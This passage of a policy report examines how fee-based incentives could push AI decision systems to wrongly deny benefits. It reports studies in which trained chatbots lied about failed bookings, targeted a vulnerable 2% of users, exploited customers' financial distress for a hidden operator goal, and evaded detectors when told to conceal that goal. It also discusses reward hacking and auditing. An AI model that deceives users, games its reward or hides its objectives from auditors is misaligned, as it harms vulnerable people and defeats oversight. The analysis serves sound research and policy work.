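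*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes public registers of conflicts, waiting periods before auditors can move to companies they have audited, and limits on the other services auditors may sell those companies. It also notes that many of the best-qualified experts own shares in AI companies, so excluding them all could leave too few auditors. AEF-1, a standard for evaluating AI systems, already requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Disclosure is useful where the public can't see who pays whom, but it would have added little in Gujarat, where the plants, auditors and regulator all knew how the audits worked and agreed that they were unreliable.

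## What happens when an AI system is optimised for the paid outcome

The auditors in Gujarat knew without being told that a reading just under the limit would keep their clients happy. Software learning from the results that earn a firm its fee can develop a similar strategy without anyone at the firm noticing.

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting it over many examples to make a number, called the reward, as large as possible. An agency wants correct decisions, but a computer can't count those directly, so developers have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for them. Money saved is an obvious choice. It works tolerably well while most savings come from stopping ineligible claims, but stopping an eligible claim saves money too. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers use the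 term reward hacking for cases where a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

A fee can affect a model in three ways. People who know what the firm earns can choose the model's settings, the model can learn from decisions by reviewers with a stake in the result, or developers can train it directly on a reward that tracks revenue.

### Settings, labels and rewards

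The strongest evidence is of people choosing settings with money in mind, as EviCore allegedly did with its cut-off. CVS judged whole models by their savings. Healthcare Dive reports that CVS first expected one algorithm to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, and several months later projected $77.3 million. A company that builds several versions and keeps the most profitable one is doing by hand what training on revenue would do automatically. There is no similar evidence from the courts, where the maker of COMPAS earned nothing extra from a high score.

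There is less evidence about models that learn from reviewers with a financial stake in the decisions. Many models learn from labels, the recorded answers to past cases. EviCore's software estimates the chance that a request will be approved, so it presumably learned from earlier decisions by EviCore's own reviewers. If those reviewers were too strict, the scores would be too low. ICE's Hurricane Score probably relies on records from BI, which earns more from stricter supervision, but nobody has shown that the records favoured BI.

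Labels can also go wrong when a model's own estimates influence later records, as could happen with nH Predict. The three invented patients from earlier needed 10, 17 and 24 days in a nursing facility. If the insurer stops paying at the estimated average of 17 and the third patient goes home, the new records show stays of 10, 17 and 17 days, an average of 14.7. If the company updates the software with similar records and again treats the estimate as a ceiling, each new estimate is

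(10 + 2 × the previous estimate) / 3.

The next two estimates are 13.1 and 12.1 days, and later ones approach 10 days, which is long enough only for the patient who recovers fastest. Every estimate matches the records. Outsiders don't know whether nH Predict's records include stays that ended because payment stopped, or how often the company updates them. The estimates would fall more slowly if some patients paid for extra days themselves, as Gene Lokken's family did.

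No public record shows a court or benefits agency using a system trained directly on a firm's revenue. The nearest example is the proposal at UnitedHealthcare to predict which refusals patients would appeal. The company says, "We do not use AI for clinical denials," according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Senators press healthcare insurers over denials*. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because firms seldom publish what they train their models to do. For now, the reasons to worry about this kind of training come from arithmetic and from experiments with other tasks.

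### Why it pays to know who will appeal

The firm in the report's first invented example earns $100 for each denial and spends $20 on it. Suppose that a reversal now costs it the fee plus a penalty of $540. Reviewers reverse a share *r* of wrongful denials and never reverse a correct one. If a claim has a probability *p* of being ineligible, the firm's expected profit from denying it is

80 − 640*r*(1 − *p*).

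This is positive when

*p* > 1 − 1/(8*r*).

The agency set the penalty at $540 because it believed *r* was 50%, which gives the right cut-off of 75%. But *r* varies from person to person. A claimant with a lawyer might get a wrongful denial reversed half the time, while one who is ill and lives alone might manage it one time in ten. For the second claimant, the expected profit from denying the claim is 80 − 64(1 − *p*), which is still $16 if she is certainly eligible and higher otherwise.

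| Chance that reviewers reverse a wrongful denial | Denying pays when *p* is above | Expected profit from denying someone certainly eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% (it always pays) | $16 |
| 25% | 50% | −$80 |
| 50% | 75% | −$240 |
| 100% | 87.5% | −$560 |

Now suppose the firm trains a system to maximise profit. It has 1,000 claims, each with a 50% chance of being ineligible. Half come from people with an *r* of 50% and half from people with an *r* of 10%. If the system can't tell the two groups apart, it faces an average *r* of 30%, and the expected profit from a denial is

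80 − 640 × 0.30 × 0.50 = −$16.

It therefore approves every claim, which is also the right result for the public. If the system can tell the groups apart, the calculation splits in two:

- likely to win a reversal: 80 − 640 × 0.50 × 0.50 = −$80, so it approves the claim
- unlikely to win a reversal: 80 − 640 × 0.10 × 0.50 = $48, so it denies the claim

The system denies all 500 people in the second group, half of them wrongly, and earns the firm $24,000. In this example, stopping an ineligible claim is worth $1,000 to the public and stopping an eligible one does $3,000 of harm, so the public loses $500,000 overall. Reviewers reverse only 25 of the denials, so the overturn rate is 5%, which would look acceptable in an annual report.

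The system can learn to deny people who are likely to give up, even if nobody asks it to and it has no list of past appellants. During training it denies different kinds of people, and some denials are more profitable than others. Any detail that correlates with giving up, such as an out-of-date phone number or a missed renewal, can help it identify the profitable ones. Deleting one of these details does little if others carry the same information.

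People can reason this way without a trained model. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the families suing UnitedHealth allege that it kept denying care because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. If reviewers reversed 0.2% of wrongful denials, the invented firm, with its $100 fee, would need a penalty of 320/0.002 − 100 = $159,900 to bring it back to the right cut-off. A firm would be very unlikely to sign a contract with that penalty.

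### What random audits change

The random audits described earlier, with 20% of denials re-decided and a penalty of $1,500 beyond the lost fee, remove *r* from the calculation. Successful appeals still restore people's benefits but no longer affect the firm's pay. The expected profit from a denial becomes

80 − 0.20 × 1,600 × (1 − *p*) = 80 − 320(1 − *p*).

This is the same for everyone with the same *p*. At *p* = 0.50, the firm loses $80 on average by denying either kind of claimant, so it gains nothing by predicting who will appeal.

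The agency may also want to keep the penalty for successful appeals. Ignoring the small overlap between audited and appealed cases, the cut-off would be about 79% for people whose denials are rarely reversed and 87.5% for people whose denials are reversed half the time. The system would still be rewarded for treating the second group more leniently, but denying everyone in the first group would no longer be profitable.

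Training can also exploit gaps in the audit. Suppose the auditors see only the file. They catch every wrongful denial when the file is complete, but only one in ten when a document has gone missing. For people with incomplete files, the effective audit rate is then 2% instead of 20%, and the expected profit is

80 − 0.02 × 1,600 × (1 − *p*) = 80 − 32(1 − *p*),

or at least $48. The system would learn to deny people with missing documents instead of people who don't appeal, and many of them may be the same people. This is another reason for auditors to contact some claimants, even when the file looks as though it supports the denial.

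### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this kind of targeting in a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then started again.

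In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

In another experiment, users asked a chatbot for advice about problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to do what they already wanted. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while still giving the others sensible advice. It did so even when those details didn't describe the minority as gullible.

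Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on a chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users, and it scored no differently from the original model. Those susceptible users are in a similar position to claimants who won't appeal, since treating them badly raises the reward and hardly affects the average.

The researchers' attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. They mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second model discard conversations it judged harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Similarly, if an agency forbids one bad ground for denial, a trained system could switch to another.

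The chatbot also applied what it learned in one setting to others, sometimes to quite different tasks. A fault learned in one benefits programme may therefore not stay there.

The result is less certain because the users were simulated. The researchers decided how the susceptible users would behave, and real ones may be harder to recognise. They found similar problems when they trained Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but these too are small and old by 2026 standards. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to find a small exploitable group without instructions to look for one, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a working benefits system.

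### Training for sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used rewards closer to the commercial ones. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each time, the model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a second method, shown in the table, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, and another model checked the results for harmful content.

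| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

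The trained version of Llama beat the original in about 56% of sales contests. Real people also chose its pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. In one example, the Qwen or Llama version trained on audience comments described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention.

The paper emphasises relative increases, which make some of these changes sound large. The 14% rise it reports in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which is much more worrying, but it fell in Llama's posts even though engagement rose. Qwen also misrepresented products more often without selling noticeably more of them, so deception doesn't seem to have been what persuaded its customers.

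Training for a commercial result therefore doesn't always make a model worse. Much depends on whether the harmful behaviour earns a reward. A false claim about a watch case may not help to sell it, but under a contingency fee, every wrongful denial that stands earns the firm money. I expect such a fee to push a model towards harm more strongly than most of the rewards in this experiment did.

### Commercial goals in a prompt

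The newest studies involve no training. The business that deploys a language model, called the operator, can give the model a commercial goal in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer doesn't see. This is most like choosing a cut-off, because a person does it deliberately.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to recommend one of two flights. The prompt encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but didn't require it, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The average rate was 64% for users who seemed well off. Most models recommended it less often to users who seemed poor, but the average for that group was still 49%.

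Users may be able to protect themselves from this kind of bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the bias in all of them, except where the sponsored product was harmful. A benefits claimant can't protect herself this way because she doesn't write the prompt, and she can't take her claim elsewhere.

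In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended without a commercial goal, then told that model to sell the other. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now," and others stated the opposite. Two language models labelled all 619,600 replies, and human checks mostly supported the labels.

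Fourteen models followed the operator's goal, and twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to promote it. One model normally told an airline customer to take a $420 refund. When given a hidden goal, it cited her lack of money as a reason to accept a $150 voucher instead. Across the nine open-source models, the goal made this use of a customer's situation more common, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for people short of money than for people who said money wasn't an issue. In an earlier experiment that Jiang and colleagues cite, advisers with a hidden objective multiplied people's odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, yet people still rated them as helpful.

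The results varied widely between models. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini often followed the goal but was less likely to use customers' money troubles to persuade them, and it advised one customer short of money against buying the seat selection it was supposed to sell. A commercial instruction evidently doesn't have to make a model promote the operator's option or exploit customers' money troubles.

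*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) describes the closest experiment to reviewing a case file. Eight models read company documents with ambiguous warning signs. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted they were still below the reporting threshold. When the prompt told the models to maximise profitability, the share of responses that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, and the share that accepted the reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points. Three of the models barely changed.

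The original instruction also warned against raising routine matters, which could have caused part of the shift. A follow-up test removed that warning and tried several goals on four of the models. A profit goal still raised the share of permissive judgements by 8.3 points, and "maximize efficiency" raised it by 9.7, while a safety goal had almost no effect. A public agency could therefore influence a model's judgement with an ordinary instruction to be efficient, even if no firm earned a fee. Because the documents were deliberately ambiguous, these shifts don't measure errors, but they show that the same evidence led to different recommendations under different goals.

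### How a trained model differs from a firm on commission

A firm and a trained model can both exploit the gap between a proxy measure and its purpose. Knowing which one did so does not help a person who wrongly loses a benefit, but the differences between firms and models matter more for prevention.

A firm's managers want money, but they may also worry about their reputation, lawsuits or the people they turn down. A model trained for profit reflects those concerns only if developers include them in the reward or earlier training has already made it more restrained. Training for profit can also produce targeting that nobody intended, so investigators may find no memo that explains it. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute, since the trained chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues usually justified harmful advice in its written reasoning as good for the user.

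A model can also find a profitable pattern faster than a firm's staff could. The chatbot in that experiment changed within a few rounds of training, whereas staff might take years to notice which claimants give up. In a benefits system, appeal results can take months, which would delay a model that learned only from new cases. But a model trained on old cases could learn the pattern before it decided its first claim.

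A fixed formula is more consistent than a workforce, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored flight in about half of its trials, so an auditor who asked it once could easily have missed the problem.

### Is a model easier to audit?

A model with a logged objective is arguably easier to audit than a workforce on commission, whose incentives may come from a supervisor's remark that nobody wrote down. A firm can keep the model's reward formula and training data, as well as its old versions and settings. An auditor who read the formula in the invented example would see that it penalises reversals but not wrongful denials that nobody challenges. She could then take 10,000 old files, change only a detail that predicts appeals, such as whether the claimant has a representative, and count how many of the model's decisions change.

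The detection results from Jiang and colleagues support this argument. Their best detector, using only the customer's message and the reply, correctly classified 83% of sales pushes by whether they exploited the customer's situation. But when the operator told the model to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals did little better than guesswork at identifying whether a push came from the operator. They scored between 53% and 61%, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. Training on examples of hidden goals raised the lower figure to 84%. If operators had to register their commercial goals, an auditor could look them up.

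A log is less useful if the objective looks harmless. "Maximise savings after reversals" sounds responsible but doesn't mention people who are too ill to appeal. The auditor therefore also has to test the model's decisions on cases like those used in training, because general tests didn't detect the targeting of the 2%. Agencies and courts may not have the access this requires, since even the court order in the nH Predict case didn't cover the code or the data.

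Fixing the faults that an audit finds also leaves the firm's financial interest in place. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes this point about developers who profit when people spend longer with a chatbot. They can correct its answers and still make every later decision about training under the same conflict of interest. The paper proposes independent review of the training itself. For a benefits system, that would mean checking the reward before training begins and before each update, since an audit of last year's version is weak evidence about a model that has since been trained on another year of appeals.

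Even a complete log covers only the model. nH Predict's objective could be to estimate accurately how many days a patient will need, with no mention of money, and an auditor would still have to check staff performance reviews to find the reported 1% target.
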